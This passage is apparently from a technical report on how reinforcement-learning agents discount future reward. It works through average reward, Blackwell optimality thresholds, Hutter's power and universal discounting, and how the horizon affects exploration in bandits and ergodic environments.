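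The average may also not exist. Hutter gives a sequence of rewards in which each run is twice as long as the last: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The average is exactly 1/3 after each run of zeros but close to 2/3 after each run of ones, so it never settles. When the average and the long-run discounted value both exist, they are equal. *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines the average by its lower limit, which here is 1/3, so that every policy has an average.

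An agent can distinguish between policies with the same average reward by comparing their running totals. A diner who alternates after pasta gets 1.0, 0.5, 1.0 and so on, while one who alternates after pizza gets 0.5, 1.0, 0.5 and so on. The first diner's total is 0.5 ahead after one evening, level after two and 0.5 ahead again after three, so the lead averages 0.25 over time. This average lead is the relative value of one state over the other.

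Relative values measure how much total reward the diner loses by choosing badly on one evening. After pizza, the diner can have pizza again for a reward of 0.6, or have pasta for a reward of 0.5 and move to a state worth 0.25 more. Pasta is better by 0.15, so a thousand evenings of pizza lose 150 in total, although the long-run average stays the same.

A finite Markov decision process has relative values of this kind if it is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The best average is then the same everywhere, and Roger and colleagues give the equation that links the average to the relative values:

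best average + value of the state = largest of (reward + expected value of the next state)

Adding a constant to all the values leaves the equation true, so only the differences between states have a meaning.

If some moves are irreversible, one state may lead to an average reward of 0.75 per step and another to 0.6. The first state's lead then grows by 0.15 per step on average, without limit. Hutter finds this acceptable, since an infinite lead still determines which state is better. The difficulty arises when the lead keeps switching from one side to the other. For example, compared with a constant reward of 1/2, his sequence of ever longer runs is behind by 0.5 after 3 steps, ahead by 1.5 after 7, behind by 2.5 after 15 and ahead by 5.5 after 31, so neither is better in the long run.

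A communicating environment may not be enough for calculating relative values. A common method starts with a guess and repeatedly applies the equation. This is certain to shrink the errors if every action in every state has at least some minimum probability of leading to one particular state. The diner's environment doesn't meet this condition, because pizza always leads to one state and pasta to the other. But if the diner tosses a coin to choose each dish, the state two evenings from now no longer depends on tonight's choice.

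Roger and colleagues use this by penalising policies that stray too far from a reference policy of this kind, and they prove that the estimates then converge. The penalty introduces a bias, because a diner who must stay close to coin-tossing can't alternate strictly. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but increases the bias.

### Finer comparisons as γ approaches 1

Relative values can also leave ties. Suppose an agent can receive only one reward, worth 1, either today or tomorrow. Both options have an average reward of 0 and a total reward of 1, so neither measure separates them, although few people would choose to wait.

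The mathematician Arthur Veinott extended these comparisons in 1969. Let ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is the interest rate that corresponds to γ. If the first reward counts as one step away, the discounted value of a fixed policy in a finite Markov decision process, for ρ close to 0, is

g/ρ + h + c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + …

Here g is the average reward and h is the relative value. Since ρ is tiny, any difference in g outweighs all the later terms. If two policies have the same g, the one with the higher h is better. If h is also the same, the one with the higher c₁ is better, and so on. A reward of 1 today has c₁ = −1 and a reward of 1 tomorrow has c₁ = −2, so today's reward ranks higher on the third term.

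An agent that compares all the terms will wait a thousand steps for a reward of 1.01 instead of 1, if it misses nothing else while waiting. It prefers an earlier reward only when the totals are equal. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025), in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, cite Veinott's result that comparing n terms is always enough in an environment with n states. They prove that far fewer can be enough if the environment is deterministic and the rewards are small whole numbers.

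### Blackwell optimality

A policy that ranks first in this comparison at every term is Blackwell optimal, meaning that it is optimal for all values of γ sufficiently close to 1. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. An agent that follows a Blackwell optimal policy doesn't need an exact γ.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof that the ranking of policies stops changing once the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. The value of a fixed policy solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients contain γ, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. An agent only has to consider policies that choose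 by the current state alone, and with finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many of these. The ranking can therefore change at only finitely many values of γ below 1, and it is fixed above the largest of them.

For the diner this is the threshold of 0.25 found earlier, and every larger γ gives the same best policy.

The proof doesn't work for the holiday example, because the agent there has to keep a count of its working days that has no upper limit. Among plans that endlessly repeat one block of work and rest, the best has 11 days of work per block at γ = 0.99 and 35 at γ = 0.999. The number of working days keeps growing as γ approaches 1, and in the limit the agent never rests. Hutter had warned that letting γ approach 1 can produce very poor behaviour, as an endless lifetime can.

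Even in a finite environment, an agent can't find the right policy by raising γ until its choice stops changing. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct an agent with three options, which it chooses between only once:

| Option | Discounted value | Value as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 |
| C | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | 8/9 |

A is best up to γ = 1/4, B is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and A is best again from 1/2 onward. But at exactly γ = 3/4, C ties with A at a value of 1, so an agent that plans with this discount factor may pick C, which is not optimal at higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik therefore define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. Here it is 3/4, even though A is optimal from 1/2 onward. They also show that which of two policies is better can switch any number of times, at any chosen values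 of γ, if the environment has enough states.

### How close to 1 the threshold can lie

A designer who knew the Blackwell discount factor could choose any larger γ and get a policy that is best in the long run. Finding the factor exactly would mean comparing all the policies, so researchers look for an upper bound on it. They use the fact that a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients can't be too close to 1 unless it equals 1.

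These guarantees have improved greatly. The newest is in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026). To apply the guarantees to the diner, we multiply the rewards by ten so that they are whole numbers. The next table gives the guaranteed γ as a quasi-horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

| | Quasi-horizon in evenings |
|---|---|
| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 25 billion |
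| Gaubert and colleagues | 1,440 |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 121 |
| True threshold, γ = 0.25 | 1.3 |

(Gaubert and colleagues also have a second family of bounds, which relied on a published theorem that lacked a necessary condition. Allamigeon and colleagues correct it.)

For an environment with n states, whole-number rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M, the newest guarantee on the interest rate at the threshold is

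ρ ≥ 1/(4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · B)

where B is the largest number of ways to choose a subset of fixed size from n + 1 objects. For two states, B is 3.

Most of this enormous range is unavoidable when chance is involved. Allamigeon and colleagues prove this with an environment that works like a ladder. In a ladder with ten rungs, the agent at the foot can either wait, for a reward of 0, or try to climb, for a reward of −1. If it climbs, it reaches each next rung with probability 1/10 and otherwise falls back to the foot. At the top, it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever.

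An attempt succeeds with a probability of one in ten billion. A patient agent should keep trying, because it will almost certainly succeed eventually and then receive rewards forever. With discounting, trying is worthwhile only if the discounted total of those rewards exceeds ten billion, which requires a quasi-horizon of about ten billion steps. With a shorter quasi-horizon the agent stays at the foot and averages 0, while with a longer one it averages 1 in the long run. The general guarantee for an environment of this size requires about 37 trillion steps. The guarantee and the example contain the same power of M, so future work can tighten the guarantee only by removing the remaining factor, which roughly doubles with each extra state.

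Environments without chance are less extreme, but Allamigeon and colleagues show that their thresholds can still require a quasi-horizon that grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states. They cite a 1996 result by Zwick and Paterson that a shorter quasi-horizon, 8Wn³, is enough to guarantee the best average reward alone in these environments. With 100 states and rewards up to 10, that is 80 million steps, compared with about 8 × 10³⁰ to guarantee Blackwell optimality.

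### Whether the threshold can serve as γ

When a designer knows the whole environment, an extreme γ is less of an obstacle than it seems from these numbers. A computer can solve a discounted problem by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, and the running time depends on how many digits γ has. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that this number stays manageable, so their threshold gives a method whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size.

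Other methods, such as policy iteration, can be very slow. Policy iteration evaluates the current policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats. The number of rounds is at most roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ), but this bound is very large when γ is this close to 1. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, even in problems without randomness. These results describe worst cases and don't show how long a typical problem takes.

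Planning is much harder for an agent that has to learn its environment. Gaubert and colleagues note that the known guarantees for learning methods require a number of samples that grows as the cube of 1/(1 − γ). For the ladder, that cube is about 10³⁰.

The agent also doesn't know M. It could estimate each probability from observed frequencies, as Allamigeon and colleagues suggest, and use the number of observations as M. But with 11 states and 1,000 observations of each action, Mⁿ⁻¹ is already 10³⁰, and more data makes the guarantee worse by increasing M. Without some assumption about the probabilities there is no guarantee, because a small enough chance of an endless reward can push the threshold arbitrarily close to 1.

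So the threshold is a poor default for γ. A designer who can accept a small loss can use a much lower value. Gaubert and colleagues report an earlier result for environments in which the agent can travel between any two states that matter in the long run. Let the diameter H be the largest expected number of steps between two such states under the quickest policy. Then γ = 1 − ε/H is enough to come within ε of the best average reward. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, this gives γ = 0.9999. The designer must still know H, which is itself a time scale that varies between environments.

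## Horizons that lengthen with the agent's age

Most of the rules so far require someone to choose a number, such as a discount factor. Hutter instead uses the agent's age to set the horizon. The agent plans about ten steps ahead after it has run for ten steps, and about a million ahead after a million.

### A horizon proportional to age

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested weights of k^(−α), which give a horizon roughly proportional to k. Hutter later put this next to a simpler rule, a window of length

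h = βk

where β is a constant. He considers the two qualitatively alike. With power weights, going from step k to step 2^(1/α)·k halves the weight, whatever k is. For α = 2, an agent of age 100 gives step 141 half the weight of step 100, and an agent of age 1,000 does the same for step 1,414.

The two rules differ in whether the agent's plans stay consistent as it ages. Power weights depend only on a step's date, so step 20 has the same weight at every age, and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem guarantees consistent plans. That guarantee does not extend to a window of equal weights. With β = 1, an agent of age 10 counts steps 10 to 19 in full and ignores step 20. At age 11 it counts steps 11 to 21, which adds two new steps at once.

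Suppose that at age 100, an agent with β = 1 receives the offer from the waiting example, which pays (j + 1)/(j + 2) after j waits. It sees 100 steps and plans to wait 99 of them for a reward of 100/101. One step later, its window extends to step 201, so it postpones stopping until then for a reward of 102/103. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never stops. The growing window fails in the same way as the fixed one, but with longer postponements.

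A window can also grow too fast. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, warns that a window ending at step k² can lead to very poor performance. His holiday example, in which s days of work in a row allow s² days of rest, shows how. Take an agent that has worked for nine days. It is now day 10, so its window ends on day 100. It can compare two plans:

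- If it stops working now, it rests for 81 days. In the ten days left over it can work for 3 and rest for 7, which makes 88 days of rest.
- If it works one more day, it can rest from day 11 to day 100, which makes 90.

So it works a tenth day. By then the window ends on day 121, and working an eleventh day looks better because it would give 110 days of rest instead of 108. The agent always plans to work just one more day, and it never rests.

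### How patience grows under power discounting

Quadratic weights, 1/(k(k + 1)), give an effective horizon of exactly k and keep plans stable. At age k, the waiting example's option of stopping after j waits is worth

(j + 1)/(j + 2) × 1/((k + j)(k + j + 1))

Comparing neighbouring values of j shows that waiting again is worthwhile as long as k + j + 2 > 2(j + 2)². The next table applies this condition to agents that receive the offer at different ages.

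| Age when the offer arrives | Waits | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 100 | 6 | 7/8 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 22/23 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 70/71 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 waits two steps before accepting, whatever its age. The quadratic agent accepts immediately when it is new and waits longer as it ages, but it always accepts eventually.

The number of waits grows only as the square root of the agent's age, because each further wait adds less to the reward. For a single reward that doubles, the wait grows in proportion to age, so an agent of age 100 will wait 41 steps and an agent of age 1,000 will wait 414.

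Quadratic weights also solve the holiday example, where planning without a limit made the agent work forever. At a large age k, the best plan starts with about 0.85√k days of work. At age 10,000, the agent works for about 85 days and then rests for about 7,200. It follows this plan, and each later round of work and rest is longer than the one before. The share of days it rests approaches 100%.

Lamont and colleagues also tested power discounting in the simulated world where their hyperbolic agent kept collecting 4 per step and never followed the path that gives 1,000 on the sixth step. With weights of 1/k^1.01, the agent took only the small reward for about 100 steps. It then alternated between the two, staying at the small reward for less time on each return, and eventually followed only the long path. Over 200 steps it collected 15,412 of the 33,000 available. Each action matched the plan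 it had made one step earlier.

A growing horizon should produce this pattern, but these weights don't explain it. At step 1, the large reward has a weighted value of 1,000/6^1.01, or about 164, while six small rewards total 9.7, so an agent that planned exactly would set out at once. Delaying the switch until about step 100 would require an exponent of around 100 instead of 1.01.

Something else in the setup must have limited the agent's performance, possibly the approximate search. Lamont and colleagues had to adjust the search for power discounting because the discount weights become so small that the search's bonus for trying out actions would otherwise outweigh them.

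Exact planning does produce the pattern when the prize is smaller. If the prize is 40 instead of 1,000, an agent with quadratic weights takes the small reward for its first nine steps, then follows the path from the tenth step on.

### The universal discount

Hutter thought that a horizon of about k might be enough for all practical needs, but he was uncomfortable with building such a limit into a theory of general intelligence. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter prefers a "universal discount" with weights of

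2^(−K(k))

where K(k) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints the number k and then stops. No valid program may be the beginning of another. This rule ensures that the weights add up to at most 1.

For most steps k, the universal weights resemble the near-harmonic ones, 1/(k·(ln k)²). They are at most 1/k for most k, and always at least a constant times the near-harmonic weight. But a step whose number has a short description weighs much more than its neighbours.

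The horizon is so long because a fixed amount of extra code turns a program that prints k into one that prints 2^k. Step 2^k therefore has at least a fixed fraction of the weight of step k, however large k is. Under quadratic weights, step 2^20 has 2.6 billion times less weight than step 20. The same argument works for any function that a program can compute, and Hutter notes that the effective horizon grows faster than all of them.

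He prefers this horizon for two reasons. It is the longest for which the total is certain to be finite and a program can still approximate it from below. It also lets the environment imitate any shorter-sighted discount. For example, shrinking the later rewards by the right amount makes the agent behave as though it used geometric weights.

Rewards have an upper limit, so they can't keep growing to cancel the effect of discounting. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives step 1,000 a weight of about 0.00004, and cancelling the discount at that step would take a reward about 23,000 times larger than normal.

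Like Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure, the proposal leaves time preference to the environment. But no program can calculate K(k) for every k, so an agent can only approximate the weights. K also depends on the programming language, and changing the language can multiply or divide the weights by a constant factor, which may be large.

The weights also give the agent odd preferences. The shortest program that outputs a typical 999-digit number is about 3,300 bits long, whereas the one for 10⁹⁹⁹ is very short. The agent would therefore prefer a reward at step 10⁹⁹⁹ to the same reward at most earlier steps. Its plans are still stable, since each weight is tied to a fixed time step, but few designers would want an agent that delays rewards because a later step has a shorter description.

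By 2006 Hutter was recommending 1/k². Part of his case for it was a theorem that connects discounting with average reward.

### When average reward and discounted value agree

Average reward covers the rewards from step 1 to step m, and discounted value covers those from step k onward. Hutter asks whether the two approach the same number as m and k grow.

He proves that they do whenever both limits exist, the rewards are bounded, and the weights have a finite sum and never increase from one step to the next. The theorem assumes nothing else about the environment, which need not be a Markov decision process and may allow the agent to make mistakes it can't undo.

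Either limit can exist without the other, though. What matters is how the quasi-horizon compares with the agent's age, which is the ratio

Γₖ/(k·γₖ)

If the ratio of horizon to age stays above some positive number, the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, and discounted value converges whenever average reward does. If the ratio stays below some finite number, the horizon grows at most in proportion to age, and average reward converges whenever discounted value does. The ratio falls to 0 for geometric weights and grows without limit for near-harmonic weights. For power weights, 1/k^(1+a), it approaches 1/a, so both conditions hold and discounted value converges exactly when average reward does.

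Three sequences of rewards show the difference. The first alternates between 1 and 0. The other two consist of runs of ones and zeros, with run lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on in the second sequence and 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in the third. The table gives the limit of the value or, if there is none, the range within which it keeps moving.

| Rewards | Average | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
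|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 0.487 to 0.513 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

With γ = 0.95 and alternating rewards, the value is always a little higher just before a 1 than just before a 0. As the runs get longer, the geometric agent at the start of a run eventually gives almost no weight to rewards beyond that run. For example, the 101st run of the second sequence begins at step 5,051 and consists of ones. It contains 99.4% of the agent's remaining weight, so the value at that step is almost 1, although half of all rewards are zeros.

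At the same step, half of the quadratic agent's weight covers about 40 runs, and the value is 0.505. In general, the average can converge only if each run is short compared with everything before it. A horizon proportional to age then covers many runs.

When each run is twice as long as the last, the quadratic agent's lengthening horizon no longer makes its value settle. At the start of a run of ones, half of the agent's weight falls in that run, a quarter in the zeros that follow, an eighth in the next ones, and so on, so the value is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. At the start of a run of zeros, it is 1/3. The average reward also moves between 1/3 and 2/3. Only near-harmonic weights spread over enough runs for the value to settle at 1/2.

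The condition that weights never increase is necessary. If an agent gives no weight to odd steps and the rewards are 1 at odd steps and 0 at even ones, its discounted value is always 0 while the average reward is 1/2. The theorem doesn't cover the universal discount because its weights jump up at simple numbers.

The theorem also concerns a given sequence of rewards, so it doesn't show that the plan with the best discounted value has the best average. Suppose an agent must choose at step 1 between a single reward of 1 now and a reward of 0.9 at every later step. Quadratic weights put half of the total weight on step 1, so the agent compares 0.5 with 0.45 and takes the immediate reward. Its average reward and discounted value then both approach 0, consistent with the theorem, but both would have approached 0.9 if it had waited.

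At age 2, the same agent would refuse this bargain because it would value refusing at 0.6 and accepting at 0.33. A rule that makes a new agent this short-sighted is risky when early choices can't be undone.

### An unknown risk of stopping

Geometric weights are right for an agent that has a known, constant chance of stopping after each step. If the chance is constant but unknown, then surviving is itself evidence that the risk is low, and an older agent has reason to expect a longer future. (The derivation that follows is this report's own working.)

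Suppose the agent stops at a constant rate λ, so that it survives t more steps with probability e^(−λt). Let its initial beliefs about λ follow a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, which has a density proportional to

λ^(a−1) · e^(−bλ)

An agent with rate λ has a chance of e^(−λk) of completing k steps. Once the agent has done so, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by this factor. The result is another gamma distribution, with the same shape a and with b + k in place of b. Averaging e^(−λt) over these new beliefs gives the chance of surviving t more steps:

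((b + k)/(b + k + t))^a

If a is greater than 1, the expected remaining life is (b + k)/(a − 1), which grows with every step the agent survives. If a is 1 or less, the expectation is infinite, although the agent is certain to stop eventually. The next table uses a = 2 and b = 10 to compare this agent with one that knows its risk is 1% per step.

| Steps survived | Expected remaining life | Chance of 100 more steps | The same chance with a known 1% risk |
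|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.8% | 37% |
| 90 | 100 | 25% | 37% |
| 990 | 1,000 | 83% | 37% |

As with a known risk, the agent should weight each reward by the chance of surviving to collect it. This chance falls as a power of (step number + b), which gives power discounting with exponent a and a shifted starting point.

For separate steps, one can recover Hutter's quadratic weights exactly, up to a constant factor. Let p be the unknown chance of stopping after each step, with density 2p between 0 and 1. The chance of surviving the k − 1 steps before step k is then 2/(k(k + 1)), which is twice the quadratic weight. The new agent is so short-sighted because, under these beliefs, its average risk of stopping after the first step is 2/3, which leaves only a 1/3 chance of reaching step 2.

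When a = 1 in this derivation, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + κt), where κ = 1/(b + k). This is the hyperbolic discounting formula, except that κ falls as the agent ages.

The hyperbolic agent in the earlier example, which used κ = 1 at both ages, planned at age 1 to wait for a reward of 1 at step 3 but took a reward of 0.6 at age 2 instead. If surviving to age 2 lowers κ to 1/2, the later reward is then worth 0.67, so the agent waits as planned. On this reading, the mistake is keeping κ fixed, not the shape of the discount curve.

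How far the horizon can grow depends on the agent's beliefs about very low risks. Suppose it knows the risk is either 1% or 10% per step and at first considers both equally likely. Its expected remaining life is 55 steps at the start, 75 after surviving ten steps and 99 after surviving fifty. After that, its expected remaining life hardly changes because the agent is almost certain the risk is 1%, and its discount weights are nearly geometric. The horizon keeps growing in proportion to age only if the agent never rules out risks arbitrarily close to zero.

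This argument, like the one for geometric weights, fails if the agent wears out or can affect its own survival. A machine that wears out has less time left as it ages, so its horizon should shrink rather than lengthen.

### The constants that remain

Hutter says that power discounting "neither requires nor introduces any artificial time-scale". One clear advantage over a fixed γ is that the horizon in seconds doesn't depend on how many steps the agent takes per second. With quadratic weights, a robot that has been running for an hour at one step a second has an effective horizon of 3,600 steps, or one hour. At two steps a second, its age and horizon would both be 7,200 steps, which is still one hour. A geometric agent's horizon would be half as long in seconds at the faster rate unless someone adjusted γ.

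Two choices remain, however, and one is the exponent β. Hutter argues that β must be of ordinary size, since a very large or very small value would need justifying. But even ordinary exponents can give very long horizons. The next table uses weights of 1/k^(1+a). Its 90% column comes from Leike's formula for an arbitrary share, and all entries are approximations for large k.

| a | Steps that hold half the weight | Steps that hold 90% of the weight | Longest wait for a single doubled reward |
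|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | 9k | 0.41k |
| 0.5 | 3k | 99k | 0.59k |
| 0.1 | 1,023k | 10 billion × k | 0.88k |

The exponent's effect depends on the decision. It is small when the agent chooses between single rewards, and the longest the agent will wait for a doubled reward stays below k however small a is.

The choice of a matters greatly for permanent changes. Suppose an agent receives 1 at every step and can give this up for d steps of training, after which it receives 2 at every step forever. The training is worthwhile if at least half of the remaining weight comes after it, so the longest training worth accepting equals the effective horizon. At age 100, an agent with a = 1 accepts up to 100 steps, while one with a = 0.1 accepts about 102,300. Making the horizon proportional to age doesn't determine which value is right, and simplicity doesn't single out Hutter's choice of a = 1, since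 a = 0.5 is also simple.

A long horizon also demands more of the agent's predictions. As Hutter points out, the proof that his agent's learned model approximates the true environment applies only when the agent's age is much greater than its horizon. Setting β = 1 never meets this condition. Setting β = 0.01 would come closer to meeting it, but that value would need justifying. Other guarantees also require shorter horizons. For example, Kim and Lee extend their results from geometric weights only to weights that fall even faster, which excludes power discounting.

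The designer's other choice is when to start counting the agent's age, which could be when the agent is switched on, when its training starts, or when someone last changed its task. If someone copies an agent that has run for a million steps, the copy could start at age 1 or at age 1,000,001, and this choice would greatly change how far ahead it plans.

The length of a step also matters. A new agent with quadratic weights has half of its total weight on the first step, which lasts a tenth of a second if the agent acts ten times a second and a minute if it acts once a minute. The difference disappears with age, since after a day both agents have a horizon of a day, but by then they may have made choices they can't reverse.

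A designer can keep a new agent from being short-sighted by adding an offset b to its age, which is the role of b in the gamma distribution. With quadratic weights and b = 1,000, the effective horizon is k + 1,000, so a new agent plans about a thousand steps ahead. Each weight is still fixed to a date, so the agent's plans remain stable.

Like 1/(1 − γ), the offset is a time scale that the designer has to choose, but its effect shrinks as the agent ages. At age 100,000 it lengthens the horizon by only 1%, whereas an agent with a fixed γ keeps the time scale its designer chose however long it runs.

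## What the horizon does to exploration and learning

An agent's horizon also affects how much it learns. Trying an unfamiliar option usually means giving up some immediate reward, but the knowledge gained can improve every later choice. The more those later choices matter, the more immediate reward an agent should be willing to give up for information.

### What a trial costs and what it earns

The standard example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Suppose lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B either always pays 1 or never pays, and the agent assigns a 20% probability to the first case. A single pull of lever B reveals which case is true.

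That pull has an expected reward of 0.2, which is 0.4 less than lever A gives. If lever B turns out to be better, the agent earns an extra 0.4 at every later step. The chance of this is 20%, so the pull adds an average of 0.08 per later step. It is therefore worthwhile if the later steps together weigh more than five times as much as the present one, which means a quasi-horizon of more than 6 steps.

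| Rule | When one trial is better than none |
|---|---|
| Known end | at least 7 steps remain |
| Moving window | the window covers at least 7 steps |
| Geometric | γ is above 0.833 |
| Quadratic | the agent's age is at least 6 |

An agent that looks only one step ahead never tries lever B, even if it goes on pulling levers for a million steps.

The agent with quadratic weights has another reason to delay trying lever B. At age 6, the next step weighs only three quarters as much as the present one, so the loss from trying the lever counts for less if the agent waits. Waiting one step is better than trying at once until the next step's relative weight reaches 5/6, at age 10. The agent is then indifferent between trying lever B at once and trying it at age 11.

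### Giving up on the better lever

A single real trial rarely settles a question. Suppose instead that each pull of a lever pays either 1 or nothing. The agent knows that lever A pays 60% of the time. Lever B pays either 80% or 40% of the time, and the agent initially considers the two rates equally likely.

A Bayes-optimal agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the policy with the highest expected value under those beliefs. Each time lever B pays, the odds that it is the better lever double, and each time it fails to pay, they fall to a third, because a good lever fails 20% of the time and a bad one 60%.

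There is a simple test for when the agent must give up. Let q be its belief that lever B is good, and suppose, generously, that one more pull would reveal the truth. The pull costs 0.2 − 0.4q now, and with probability q it gains 0.2 at every later step. With geometric weights, this is worthwhile only if

q/(1 − q) > 1 − γ

An actual pull reveals less, so once the odds are below 1 − γ, the agent never pulls lever B again. Pulling lever A gives it no information about lever B, so its beliefs don't change and its horizon doesn't grow.

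| γ | Odds below which the agent gives up | Failures in a row that are enough | Chance of this if lever B is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 to 10 | 3 | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 1 to 100 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 1 to 1,000 | 7 | 0.001% |

The risk is higher than the last column shows, because the agent may abandon the better lever earlier or after other sequences of results. A larger γ lowers the chance that the agent will use the worse lever forever, but that chance is above zero for every γ below 1.

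The agent is still planning well when this happens. Hutter proves that a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment the agent considers possible and better in at least one. An agent that tested lever B for longer would do better if the lever is good and worse if it is bad.

With quadratic weights, the agent doesn't give up on lever B permanently. The same calculation puts the limit at odds of 1 to k + 1, so the limit keeps falling as the agent ages. After three failures from even odds, the odds are 1 to 27, and the agent stays with lever A at least until age 26. From about age 700, however, pulling lever B another 20 times and keeping it if at least 14 pulls succeed is better than never trying it again. The agent's best plan must therefore include another trial eventually, and because its plans are stable, it carries the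 trial out.

### Learning in ergodic environments

Hutter proved in 2002 that this holds far beyond slot machines. He calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments if its value approaches that of an agent that knew the true environment from the start, whichever environment in the class that is. In the discounted case, this must happen after every possible history of actions, including one in which the agent has learnt nothing useful.

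His main theorem concerns a Bayes-optimal agent with a finite or countable list of possible environments, each with a positive initial probability. If some policy is self-optimising for that list, the agent's policy is too.

The proof uses a short inequality. Suppose some other policy loses at most 0.001 of value in every environment on the list. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value averaged over the agent's beliefs, so its average loss is also at most 0.001. If the agent gives the true environment a probability of 2%, the Bayes-optimal policy's loss there is weighted by 0.02 in that average and can be at most 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. This limit shrinks to zero as the other policy's loss does, provided that the probability the agent gives the true environment doesn't also shrink to zero, and Hutter shows that with probability 1 it doesn't.

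Hutter completes the argument by finding one self-optimising policy for ergodic Markov decision processes. He requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often. An agent with a known lifetime of m steps can act at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimate the transition probabilities, and then follow the best policy for those estimates. With a lifetime of a million steps, it explores for 10,000 of them, or 1%. The error in its estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so it is also around 1%, up to a constant factor that depends on the environment.

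With discounting, the agent can explore in the same way at any age, but the exploration must take up a vanishing share of the remaining weight. Hutter's condition for this is that the ratio of neighbouring weights, γₖ₊₁/γₖ, approaches 1. Weights of 1/k² and quadratic weights both satisfy it. At age 10,000, an agent with quadratic weights puts 1% of its remaining weight on the next 100 steps. An agent with γ = 0.99 puts 63% on them at any age, so a trial of that length always takes up most of its remaining weight. Hutter remarks that geometric discounting "does not allow self-optimizing policies".

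He described his agent as the first purely Bayesian one to have this guarantee while following a single consistent policy. Earlier approaches had used a hand-made exploration schedule, a horizon chosen beforehand or geometric weights. He believed the result was new even for bandits.

A geometric agent can still learn ergodic environments if its designer makes it explore more than its own objective justifies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) state in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that several common methods are enough for learning in Markov decision processes, including one that occasionally takes a random action. With a growing horizon, the agent's own objective justifies the extra exploration.

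### Trials that take as long as the agent's life so far

A long horizon becomes a disadvantage when the agent must handle a much wider range of environments. Lattimore and Hutter consider every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate. These environments need not be Markov decision processes, and in some of them the agent can make mistakes it can never undo.

Two standards of success are based on the gap between the best possible value and the agent's own value, given what it has done so far. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap approaches zero in every environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over time approaches zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes as long as the fraction of time it spends on them approaches zero.

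For quadratic weights, not even a weakly optimal policy exists. The proof uses an agent with two actions, "up" and "down". Up always gives a reward of 1/2, and down gives 1/4. But in some versions of the environment, if the agent chooses down at every step from some age t to age 2t, down gives a reward of 1 from then on.

To find out whether there is anything to unlock, an agent of age t must choose down for about t steps. Under quadratic weights, those steps contain half of its remaining weight, so an unsuccessful trial reduces value by 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, measured at the start. During the first half of the trial, the gap is always more than 1/16. The average gap over the agent's life up to age 2t is therefore more than 1/64, whatever t is.

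The agent then fails whatever it does:

- If it runs such trials again and again forever, its average gap keeps rising above 1/64 in the version with nothing to unlock.
- If it stops running them after some age T, there is a version in which only a trial after T unlocks the reward. In that version, choosing down forever is worth 5/8, while the agent gets at most 1/2, so the gap never falls below 1/8.

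In a bandit, the length of a useful trial doesn't depend on the agent's age, so the trial gives up a smaller share of the value as the horizon grows. Here the trial grows as fast as the horizon, so that share stays constant.

A geometric agent avoids this problem mainly because it gives the distant prize too little weight to justify pursuing it. At age 100 with γ = 0.95, a trial would take 100 steps, and even with a certain prize at the end, the trial would be worth only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for choosing up. Ignoring the prize is therefore optimal by the agent's own weights. The theorem shows that short-sighted agents have an easier standard to meet, not that they earn more, because it measures each agent against the best it could do by its own weights.

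For geometric weights, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent. It keeps a list of all possible environments and normally acts as though the first one that fits its history were true. At step t, it has a 1/t probability of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. With natural logarithms, around a hundred of its first million steps are exploratory.

There are infinitely many bursts, and they get longer without limit, so they eventually cover any fixed number of steps. If the agent's model kept causing serious losses, some burst would eventually contain the right sequence of actions and expose the error. Lattimore and Hutter expect the proof to extend to horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of age.

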